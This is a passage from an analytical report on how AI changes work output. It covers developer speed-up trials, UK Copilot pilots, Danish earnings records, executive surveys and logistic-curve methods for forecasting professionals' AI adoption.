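The researchers gave everyone AI, set the task and counted only active human time. This avoided the main problems of METR's late-2025 trial, in which developers refused to take part, held back tasks or struggled to time their work.

The study has no comparison with working without AI, so the 1.8 can't be compared with the threefold speed-up in METR's survey. It also covers only one task, which has a clear numerical score, so an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that work. Gains on vaguer tasks, such as deciding what a program should do, could be much smaller. The researchers describe the study as a pilot.

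### Whether the perception gap has closed

The perception gap has probably narrowed since early 2025, but nobody has shown that it has closed. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI cut their time by a fifth, but it made them slower. Later evidence favours a real saving, so the belief that AI helps is now probably right for most developers. The size of the gain is still in doubt, and developers' estimates of it have risen as the tools have improved. The median answer in METR's 2026 survey was a threefold speed-up, which means cutting time by two thirds.

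Applying the early-2025 gap between estimated and measured speed to the 2026 answers gives an idea of the uncertainty. The early-2025 developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the 2026 respondents did the same, their threefold speed-up would be twofold, and their gains in value would be between 0.9 and 1.3 times instead of 1.4 to 2. Subtracting the gap in percentage points lowers the speed-up further. Taking 39 points from a 67% time saving leaves 28%, a speed-up of 1.4 times. The data give no reason to prefer either correction, and perhaps neither applies to the 2026 respondents, who are different people using much better tools.

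Comparing surveys with trials in general doesn't settle the matter either. Surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments, but METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so some of the difference is real improvement in AI. Experiments can also underestimate the gains, since recent trials have lost the developers and tasks that stood to gain most. The only study METR knows of that collected both beliefs and measurements of the same quantity from the same people is its own trial of early 2025.

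A new trial of that kind would need three things:

- The researchers set the tasks or fix them in advance, and chance decides who may use AI.
- Each developer estimates, after finishing, how long the work would have taken without it.
- The researchers publish the believed and measured speed-ups as ratios, with confidence intervals.

If the two ratios agreed within their margins of error in several trials, on both ordinary work and scored tasks, the gap would have closed for practical purposes. Agreement in one trial wouldn't be enough, because the real effect could be rising and only happen to equal what developers believed at the time.

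A small trial could detect a threefold speed-up if developers are right about it. If task times typically vary by a factor of 2.7 around their average, a trial would need about 13 tasks in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a threefold speed-up, and about 470 for a speed-up of 1.2 times. A modest trial that found no clear effect would be strong evidence against the threefold claim.

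Recruiting people is the main expense in a study that takes AI away from them. The median respondent in METR's survey would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. Taken literally, this means a developer earning $12,000 a month would want about $3,500 to go without it. METR considers the 29% figure weak, partly because Claude estimated the salaries and partly because the answers varied enormously, with some people offering more than their whole pay. METR has suggested making such questions real by removing some respondents' access for a month, which would also produce a comparison group.

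An easier, partial test would add a question to the fixed-task design. Participants who had used both models before could estimate how much longer the task would have taken with the older one, and researchers could compare their answers with the measured 1.8. This would show whether developers can now judge a difference in speed as they experience it, which they failed to do in early 2025.

METR also wants to survey the same people again. In March 2027 it could compare their forecast of 2.5 times with what they then report, which would test their consistency but not their accuracy, since both figures are self-reported. METR recommends asking managers too, who may be better placed to judge because they see what a team delivers and decide what to spend on AI.

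## From hours saved to output and earnings

Saved time adds to output only when people use it to do more work. Most surveys ask only how much time AI saves, so even an accurate answer can overstate how much more people produce.

### The four quantities behind an output gain

For a profession or a firm, the output gained from saving time is roughly

*u* × *p* × *s* × *c*

- *u* is the share of workers who use AI.
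- *p* and *s* are, as before, the share of those workers' hours that goes on tasks done with AI and the fraction by which AI shortens those tasks.
- *c* is the share of the saved time that people turn into extra output.

In a hypothetical group of 100 lawyers, each works 40 hours a week. Eighty of them use AI for a quarter of their hours, it shortens that work by a fifth, and half of the saved time goes into extra output. Of the group's 4,000 weekly hours, AI affects 800 and saves 160. The extra output is worth 80 hours, a gain of 2% (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5). A survey showing that 80% of these lawyers use AI and a trial showing that it shortens tasks by 20% could therefore both be correct, even though the group's output rises by only 2%.

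Surveys give the least information about *c*. They measure *u* directly, though with some bias, and a few include enough questions about tasks to estimate *p* roughly. Randomised trials can measure *s*. Hardly anyone measures *c*, so the gain in this example could be anywhere from 0% to 4%.

In the five-centre study of ambient scribes, clinicians saved 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours, or 3.3%, and saw 1.7% more patients than they otherwise would have, so *c* was roughly a half. A clinic can fill spare minutes with another appointment more easily than a programmer can fill them with another feature.

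*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that 85% of the Danish chatbot users surveyed said they moved the time they saved to other job tasks. About 30% said they spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. People could evidently choose several answers, and the answers don't show how many minutes went to each use or what the other tasks were worth. If people do their most valuable work first, the tasks that fill a freed hour are worth less than average and *c* is below 1. But *c* could be above 1 for a doctor who spends less time typing notes and more time treating patients.

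The formula also leaves out changes in quality and the work that AI creates for other people. In the Danish survey, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

### Work that people would otherwise have skipped

Reported time savings also overstate the gain when people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, like the researcher's dashboards that weren't worth building by hand. If such a task takes 15 minutes with AI and would have taken two hours without it, the reported saving is an hour and three quarters, but the real gain for someone who chooses tasks sensibly is somewhere between zero and that figure. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff surveys overstate gains because respondents think about the tasks they do now, including those they took on because AI made them quick.

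Britain's Department for Business and Trade has measured how much such tasks matter. It gave 1,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, for three months in late 2024, according to *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For one week, users kept a diary of how long each task took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they had used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If they hadn't used the result, or wouldn't otherwise have done the task, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss.

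The table shows the average hours saved per task for some of the 15 kinds of task with published figures. The last row gives the average across all 15, weighted by how often people did each one.

| Task | As reported | Counting unused results as losses | Also counting tasks done only because of Copilot as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
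| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All 15 kinds | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The diarists each recorded just under five tasks a week, so the two adjustments together cut their reported savings from about an hour a day to about 26 minutes. Most of the reduction comes from tasks that people did only because they had Copilot.

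The second adjustment probably goes too far, because it treats the extra tasks as worthless. Some were experiments with a new tool, but people who chose to brainstorm with Copilot presumably got something out of it. If the diarists judged their times correctly, the average saving per task was therefore probably between the values in the last two columns, or 0.5 to 0.9 hours.

Staff may not have saved as much time as their diaries showed. The evaluators also watched 11 staff do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others, and did it better. But they took longer over data analysis and did it worse, although the diaries had shown a time saving for that task. Eleven people are far too few to settle the question, and the two groups may have differed in skill.

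The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings from Copilot had raised productivity. But it said that testing this was not a key aim of the trial and that it had collected little data on productivity, so the finding is not evidence that Copilot had no effect on output.

The Department for Work and Pensions relied on what staff reported. Its *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers 3,549 staff who had Copilot between October 2024 and March 2025, and compares their survey answers with those of non-users. The estimated saving was 19 minutes a day (Markson, *Copilot trial*, 2026). The comparison with non-users makes this better than a survey of users alone, but the department didn't hand out licences at random and had no data from before the trial, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts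 job satisfaction*.

Both departments also took part in the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, which gave licences to 20,000 staff. Users reported saving 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). Savings of 19 to 26 minutes are 4% to 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. That is an estimate of *p* × *s* for licence holders, and the effect on output also depends on *c*.

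### Danish pay records

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in late 2023 and late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours. They covered 11 occupations, including lawyers and software developers but not doctors. They worked with Statistics Denmark to invite 115,000 people each time, and about 25,000 answered.

Only about one in five people replied, but the researchers could check for selection bias in ways that most survey organisers can't. They knew the age, earnings and wealth of the people who didn't reply. They also randomly varied the incentive for taking part, and found that the results didn't depend on how willing people were to answer.

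In late 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used it nor had such an employer. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. The records show that both groups already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a survey alone might have made AI appear to raise earnings. From then until December 2024, users' earnings and hours changed no differently from those of non-users, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day.

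Respondents didn't expect otherwise. Asked whether chatbots had affected their earnings, 97.7% of users said no.

Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the paper with pay records up to June 2024, gives a reason. Users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, and only 3% to 7% of that gain showed up in their pay. That would raise earnings by 0.1% to 0.2%, too little to detect. The 2.8% also suggests that the 5% saving in the illustration above was too high for 2024. Using the lower figure reduces the output gain from 2% to about 1.1%.

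The finding is weaker for any single profession. The earlier version could generally rule out only changes larger than 6% within an occupation, so a 3% gain for Danish lawyers or developers would be consistent with the data. The records also end before coding agents spread in 2025, and the researchers have not published a later survey round.

Earnings also don't measure output, because employers or clients could have kept any gain, and workers may have had easier days at the same pay. The researchers had firms' financial accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't test whether firms that encouraged AI produced more per worker.

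The only measure that changed was the rate at which people moved to new occupations. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased their hours in their current occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more of them had recently moved into it. Earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. The researchers think AI may help newcomers make up for missing expertise. But people often change occupation for higher pay, so comparing these users with non-users who also switched would be a better test.

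### What executives have seen and what they expect

Executives know their firm's sales and headcount, so they should be better placed than employees to notice a rise in output. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It asked how AI had affected their firms over the past three years and what effects they expected over the next three.

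| | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Executives reporting or expecting no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Average effect on productivity (sales per employee) | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Average effect on employment | About 0 | −0.7% |

About 69% of the firms used AI, so the small past effect isn't just due to firms not using it. It may reflect light use, since the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

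The averages are rough because the survey offered only five answers. The researchers counted any gain under 5% as 2.5% and any larger gain as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent had no suitable option and may well have chosen "no impact". If all of the 89% who chose that answer had actually gained half a percent, the average past gain would be about 0.7%, more than twice the published figure.

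The same method makes the forecast depend heavily on a few optimists. The 12% of executives who expected a gain of more than 5% account for 0.9 percentage points of the 1.4% average.

These executives have a good record of forecasting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead, which Yotzov and colleagues offer as a reason to trust them. But a claim about AI's effect is harder to check than a sales forecast, because even in 2029 nobody at a firm will know what its sales would have been without AI. Executives will have to guess, much as the developers in METR's first trial did. British executives have also become more optimistic. In early 2025 they expected a gain of 1.5% over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.9%, although 89% of them reported no effect so far.

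Executives in a second American survey reported much larger gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives about AI for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. According to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, the executives reported an average labour productivity gain of 1.8% for 2025 and expected 3.0% for 2026. The 2025 figure is about six times the gain that executives in the other survey reported over three years. A few very large answers can raise a simple average considerably, whereas the other survey offered five options and counts every answer above 5% as 7.5%. The samples also differ, although the Atlanta Fed economist Brent Meyer worked on both studies.

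### National productivity

Official statistics can help judge between these surveys. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

If AI were adding 1.8% a year across the whole economy, it would account for nearly all of that growth, leaving 0.3% a year for every other improvement in how Americans work. This is hard to believe, so the 1.8% is probably too high, or typical only of the kind of firm that answered the survey. The smaller survey figure, about 0.1% a year, would be too small to detect in the national total.

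Even the productivity gain that American executives expect from AI would be hard to detect. Yotzov and colleagues put it at 2.3% over three years, a little under 0.8 points a year, and productivity growth can change by that much for other reasons. Gains in a single profession would have even less effect. If a profession that produces 1% of national output became 10% more productive, national productivity would rise by about 0.1%.

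The national figure is more useful against very large claims. Yotzov and colleagues cite two well-known forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Briggs and Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 points every year for a decade. (Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, which also allows for capital, and theirs is for output per worker or hour.)

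Acemoglu's method resembles the formula above. It multiplies the saving on each task by that task's share of the economy, so the total stays small unless AI speeds up a large part of all work. The latest figure of 2.1% gives no sign that gains on the Goldman Sachs scale have begun, but we can't tell from it whether AI's effect matches Acemoglu's forecast or is zero.

### Late gains or no gains

The main reply to this evidence is that gains from a new technology arrive late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms have to train staff, redesign jobs and connect new tools to old systems before they benefit. The paid hours employees spend on this work produce nothing to sell, so measured productivity stays flat or dips before it rises. Economists call this a productivity J-curve.

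Humlum and Vestergaard think the Danish data fit this pattern. Among users in workplaces with active AI initiatives, about 17% had taken on new kinds of task because of chatbots. The researchers sorted the new AI-related tasks into types:

- About 42% involved generating content, ideas or data insights.
- About 35% involved checking AI's output, or ethics and compliance.
- About 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as writing usage policies.

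The argument that gains from AI are only delayed works best for tasks such as writing a usage policy. Once the policy exists, maintaining it takes less time, and the hours can go back into ordinary work. But AI output needs checking for as long as AI makes mistakes. If this takes up most of the saved time, the gain may never arrive, although better models could reduce the need for checking.

If the gains are only delayed, they should also grow with time since adoption. In Denmark, the pay of people who had started using chatbots by late 2023 had risen no more than that of non-users by December 2024. The same was true of workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, offered training and provided a company chatbot. This is some evidence against a delay, but two years may be too short for the gains to appear.

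A longer record does show a growing change in employment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. It compared each firm's employment with its own earlier trend, then compared these results with those of firms not using AI. After two years, the adopters were about 6% further below trend than the others, and by late 2025 about 11%. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people. Wages didn't change.

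The widening gap could reflect a delayed effect of AI, but Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused it. A small firm that plans to keep few staff may both adopt AI and stop hiring for that reason. Having fewer staff raises productivity only if the firm still produces as much, and about half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable.

Humlum and Vestergaard, by contrast, found no difference in total hours between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't, and ruled out effects above 2%. Their records end a year earlier, but this probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since the central bank's gap was already about 6% after two years. The studies also define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison group included many workplaces where people used AI without encouragement. Even where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, about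 41% of workers had used one for their job, which would make any effect of AI look smaller.

To tell whether gains are delayed or absent, researchers would need data on output per hour, such as Danish firms' accounts for 2023 onwards, linked to the date when each firm reorganised its work around AI. They should compare firms using the same tools on the same date, because AI models keep improving and a firm that does better in 2027 than in 2025 may simply have a better model.

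If gains come late, firms that reorganised early should be ahead of those that started later, and the early firms' staff should spend less time setting up AI. If reorganising brings no gain, the early firms would be no further ahead after four or five years than after one.

The argument that gains from AI are delayed also can't be tested without a deadline, and the executives' forecast provides one. They expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% by around the end of 2028. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the survey twice a year. If the same firms still report a gain of about 0.3% at the end of the forecast period, the argument will be much weaker.

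## Building a forecast of AI adoption from surveys

Adoption forecasts need a deadline as much as productivity forecasts do, and they are easier to check, because many of the surveys recur every year or every quarter. A forecaster can build one in seven steps:

1. Fix the quantity, the date and the source that will settle the forecast.
2. Collect past figures from that source, keeping only the rounds that asked the question in the same words.
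3. Fit a logistic curve and extend it to the date.
4. Correct for selection bias if the forecast is about the whole profession and not just the next survey result.
5. Add stated plans only after multiplying them by a past conversion rate.
6. Widen the range, especially where a new product could change how people work.
7. Score the forecast when the result comes out, and use the error to set the next range.

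Organisers change or drop their surveys, so the first step should include a fallback. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who forecast AI's progress every month. One question asks what share of US work hours people will do with help from generative AI. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market version of the question, the answer will come from a future edition of a study by economists at the St. Louis Fed or from a similar study chosen by an expert panel.

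### The logistic curve

The S-shaped curve has a long history in the study of farming. In 1943 the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross published interviews with 259 Iowa farmers about hybrid corn, which had spread slowly at first and then much faster, as Beck recounts in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*. By 1945, about 20 years after the first company began selling the seed, farmers were planting it on 90% of the Corn Belt.

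The logistic curve is the simplest formula with this shape. If *s* is the share of people using a tool, then

growth per year = *b* × *s* × (1 − *s*)

Growth depends on *s* because people learn from those who already use the tool, and on 1 − *s* because fewer people are left to start as adoption spreads. The constant *b* determines how fast adoption spreads. To find it, a forecaster converts each share into log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), the natural logarithm of users divided by non-users. On a logistic curve, the log-odds rise by *b* every year, so they form a straight line that is easy to extend. At a *b* of 0.4, growth peaks at 10 percentage points a year when half the people have adopted, and going from 10% to 90% takes about 11 years.

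This version of the curve ends at 100%. If some people will never need the tool, the forecaster can set a lower ceiling and express adoption as a share of it.

### Forecasting doctors' use of AI for documentation

The American Medical Association has asked doctors three times whether they use AI for "documentation of billing codes, medical charts or visit notes". This forecast, made in December 2026, is for the share who will select that item in a survey around January 2027. It is void if the association runs no survey by mid-2027. The item counts any use and includes AI that suggests billing codes, so it covers more than ambient scribes.

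The wording of the question has stayed the same, but the 2026 figure includes some doctors who didn't finish the questionnaire, a small inconsistency that a forecaster has to accept.

| Survey | Share using AI for documentation | Log-odds | Yearly rise since the last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 13% | −1.90 | – |
| November 2024 | 21% | −1.32 | 0.46 |
| January–February 2026 | 28% | −0.94 | 0.33 |

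Growth in use seems to be slowing, but the evidence for that is weak. Each survey had 1,100 to 1,300 responses from doctors, so the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 0.15, which is larger than the difference itself. Projecting both rates, along with the 0.40 average for the whole period, is safer.

| Yearly rise in log-odds | January 2027 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
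| 0.33 | 35% | 43% |
| 0.40 | 37% | 46% |
| 0.46 | 38% | 49% |

In 2024, 80% of doctors considered AI documentation relevant to their practice. Setting the ceiling at 80% lowers the projections for January 2028 by only one or two points, but it cuts the January 2032 projection at the average rate from 81% to 70%.

A forecast for all US doctors needs a correction for selection, but a forecast of the next survey's result doesn't, because that survey will probably attract much the same kind of doctor as the last one. If AI users are *k* times as likely as non-users to answer, the correction divides the odds of AI use by *k*, which lowers the line without changing its slope. With *k* between 1.2 and 2.1, the range from the vaccine surveys, the forecast of 35% to 38% for January 2027 falls to between 20% and 34%. Judging by usage logs, the same correction seems to have made the figure for research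 summaries less accurate, so the range for all doctors should still extend to 38%.

If doctors followed their own plans, adoption would be much higher, reaching 61% by the end of 2026 among those who found the use relevant. Applying the latest conversion rate for documentation, about 0.2, to those plans lowers the figure to 35%.

This agreement with the curve is weaker support than it looks because both calculations base their pace of growth on the same rise from 21% to 28%. If that rise was unusually small, both forecasts will be too low. The share of doctors planning to start within a year is more independent evidence. It was 34% in November 2024 and 33% in early 2026, which gives no sign that growth is about to speed up.

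### The jump that the curve would have missed

The same method would have badly underestimated the use of AI for research summaries. The share of doctors using AI for them rose from 6% in August 2023 to 13% in November 2024, according to the American Medical Association. That is an increase of 0.68 a year in log-odds, faster than for documentation. Extending that trend to early 2026 gives 25%, but the survey found 39%.

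Random sampling error alone gives the forecast an 80% range of about 20% to 30%, which still misses the actual figure of 39%. To reach that level, the log-odds had to rise by about 1.25 a year, almost twice the earlier pace.

The table applies the method to the six uses for which the association published figures in all three surveys.

| Use of AI | Forecast for early 2026, made from the 2023 and 2024 surveys | Actual |
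|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 31% | 28% |
| Research summaries | 25% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 27% | 30% |
| Chart summaries | 17% | 28% |
| Translation | 17% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 13% | 17% |

The average error was 6 points, about the same as for the simpler methods tested earlier. Five of the six forecasts were too low, so the curve was biased as well as imprecise.

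Nothing in the two earlier surveys suggested that use of research summaries would jump this much. But OpenEvidence's traffic was growing quickly by the middle of 2025, and a forecaster who checked usage data between surveys could have raised the forecast months before the next survey. The curve is least reliable for tools that professionals can start using without asking anyone, as doctors did with research summaries. Lawyers' use of AI jumped similarly in 2025.

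### Setting the range and scoring it

These past errors give a better range than sampling error does. Applying the table's worst overestimate and worst underestimate to the documentation curve, in log-odds and scaled to one year, gives a share between 34% and 50% in January 2027. The table has only six cases, so the lower end should come down a little. A reasonable forecast is a median of 38% and an 80% range of 32% to 50%. The median is at the top of the trend because most of the earlier forecasts were too low.

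For January 2028, the same allowance gives a range of about 40% to 73%, which includes both a slow spread and near-saturation. The curve's own range of 43% to 49% is much narrower, but it assumes that no new product will affect adoption.

To score the forecast, the forecaster can use a penalty for each of the three numbers: the low end, the median and the high end. These are the 10%, 50% and 90% points of the forecast, so each has a level *τ* of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. For a forecast number *q* and a result *x*, the penalty is

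*τ* × (*x* − *q*) if the result is above *q*, and (1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *x*) if it is below

Lower totals are better. A rival who trusts the curve completely might forecast 35%, 37% and 38%. If the survey result is 37%, the rival's penalty is 0.3 and the wider forecast's is 2.3. If it is 45%, the penalties are 11.3 and 5.3, respectively. The rule therefore rewards a narrow range only when the forecaster has good reason for it.

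### The dispute over how fast AI spreads

Without at least two comparable survey rounds on a tool, forecasters have no trend to extend. They can instead base the forecast on how comparable older technologies spread, as Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) does. The forecast's accuracy depends on which technologies they treat as comparable and on whether AI spreads faster than those technologies did.

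The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread slowly, however good it becomes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they separate four stages: better models, useful products, people learning to use them, and changes in organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models don't remove the limits on the later ones. They write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

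They note that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but, by their account, took roughly another year to reach 200 million. In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of physicians using AI to assist with diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They also argue that earlier technology has already sped up much of the work AI can do, and that regulation often slows the rest.

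People who think AI is spreading unusually fast compare it with earlier general-purpose technologies. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*. The personal computer had reached 20% after three years. Wagener (2025), in *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, a report from a technology industry association, calls generative AI the most rapidly adopted general-purpose technology in history and argues that each such technology has spread faster than the last. About three in five American adults had used it in under three years, and daily use rose from 12% to 17% in eight months.

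The two sides disagree largely about which number to look at. In the slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares the 40% of adults who use generative AI with the 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours in which they use it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming later raised their estimate of the share of work hours to between 1.6% and 6.6%. Using their Real-Time Population Survey, they also found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer overall, but only about as fast at work.

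Their survey is the most useful for settling the dispute, because they ask the same question every quarter and aim to represent American workers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data website, gives the results for any use at work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives weekly use and hours.

| Measure, US workers | Late 2024 | Spring 2026 |
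|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Used it for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which they use it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

A logistic curve fitted to all eight quarters of the first row rises by 0.35 a year in log-odds. At that rate, the share would take 12 to 13 years to go from 10% to 90%. The log-odds of the hours share rise a little more slowly, by about 0.30 a year. AI models improved greatly over these quarters, but growth in use at work didn't speed up in any lasting way, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

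Other series also show that AI use is broad but shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% do at least half use it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) measures "deep" adoption, defined as using AI to carry out tasks in a firm's business processes. Deep adoption rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025, and technology firms accounted for two thirds of the 2025 figure.

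The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role and recruits its panel by random sampling, according to EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025). Kelly Education's *Technology & innovation* reports that the share using AI daily rose from 8% to 10% between the second and third quarters of 2025, and the share using it at least a few times a year rose from 40% to 45%.

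The professions provide the best evidence for the faster view. In professional, scientific and technical services, which include law firms and many software companies, the share of workers using generative AI rose from 52% to 70% in the year to spring 2026, according to FRED. In log-odds, that is a rise of about 0.73 a year, twice the national pace. However, 10 points of the increase came in a single quarter, which suggests the sample is noisy.

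AI use in Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples has also changed since they chose them. By 2026, 17% of doctors used AI to assist with diagnosis. According to the guide, GPT-5 sharply raised the use of thinking models by switching to them automatically, so a product change overcame that barrier almost at once.

Usage logs could test both views without relying on people's memory, but AI companies publish incompatible figures. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares national figures from three of them. Anthropic reports Claude usage per 100,000 working-age people, while Microsoft reports the share of working-age people who use any of several AI tools. Neither measure is broken down by profession. For software, the nearest survey equivalent is FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* series for computer and mathematical occupations, which begins in late 2024.

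The evidence so far suggests that AI has reached people at least as quickly as earlier technologies did, but its share of their work is growing more slowly. A forecaster doesn't need to decide whether AI spreads quickly or slowly in general, because each measure grows at its own rate. Doctors' use of AI for documentation has grown at close to the national pace and their use of it for research summaries at about three times that pace, so a single general view would have been a poor guide even within one profession.

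### What expert panels forecast

The clearest forecasts of AI use at work come from Murphy and colleagues' panel. In 2025, the median expert expected people to use AI in 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The table compares the experts' medians with a logistic extrapolation of the survey's figures for late 2024 and spring 2026.

| | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
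|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Survey | 5.2% (early 2026) | About 10% if the trend holds | About 21% if the trend holds |

TechInformed reported the survey's figure of 5.2% for January and February 2026. The experts' forecast of 4% for 2025 was slightly too low, but they overestimated growth. The panel had seen a baseline of 2% for late 2024, so its forecast implied that the share would double in about a year. Bick and colleagues later revised the baseline to 4.1%, and the share grew by only about a quarter from there. The low baseline and the overestimated growth partly cancelled out, so checking only the level would make the experts' forecast look better than it was.

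*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this kind of anchoring, along with framing and selection bias, among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It recommends surveying the same people again, which helps separate real changes of mind from noise.

The experts were also very unsure. When Murphy and colleagues combined every expert's range into one distribution for 2030, the middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. The survey had already reached 6.3% by spring 2026, so the quarter of the distribution below 7.3% now implies almost no growth for more than four years. The public's forecast of 10% also looks too low, since the present trend would reach it around the start of 2028. But a straight line through the same survey figures gives only about 13% for 2030, and it isn't yet clear from the data which shape is right.

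Experts have often underestimated what AI can do. Both experts and forecasters with proven records set their expectations too low on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In spring 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for one new model, up from 1.5, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

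Revenue is a closer measure of AI adoption than benchmarks are. In a separate exercise for 2025, forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Revenue can grow because existing users pay for more, so the underestimate doesn't show that the number of users grew faster than expected. But it is a reason to leave room for outcomes above the median in any forecast of hours or tasks.

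### Common errors and how they show

Most forecasting errors leave a pattern that a forecaster can look for before or after the result comes out.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Extending a straight line from a low share | Forecasts fall short while adoption is speeding up, then overshoot after the halfway point |
| Reading a change of wording as growth | The jump comes in the same round as the new question, and the next round returns to the old pace |
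| Starting the trend at an unusual round | Dropping one round changes the slope a great deal |
| Treating plans as future use | Forecasts are too high round after round, and by more for tools that an employer has to buy |
| Correcting for selection when the same survey will settle the forecast | Results come in above the forecast by about the same distance in log-odds each time |
| Counting the same evidence twice | Two methods agree closely, but changing one past figure moves both |
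| Taking the range from sampling error alone | Far more than one result in five falls outside the 80% ranges |
| Relying on a provisional baseline | The organiser revises past figures, and forecasts of level and growth miss in opposite directions |
| Forecasting a measure that is nearly full | Forecasts keep coming true while the work changes in ways the measure can't record |

The starting point can make a large difference to the slope of a trend, as it does in the national series. Use at work dipped from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.0% in the fourth. A line from the third quarter to spring 2026 rises by 0.29 a year in log-odds, while a line from the fourth quarter rises by 0.40. Fitting all the rounds together avoids having to choose a starting point, but there are only three rounds for doctors, so each one strongly affects the fit.

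It is hard to tell from one forecast whether its ranges are too narrow, because any single result can fall outside a good range. Forecasting all seven of the association's published uses would give seven results from one survey. They wouldn't be fully independent, since a change in who answers would push them all the same way. If all seven miss in the same direction, the forecaster should suspect a change in who answered before suspecting the adoption curve.
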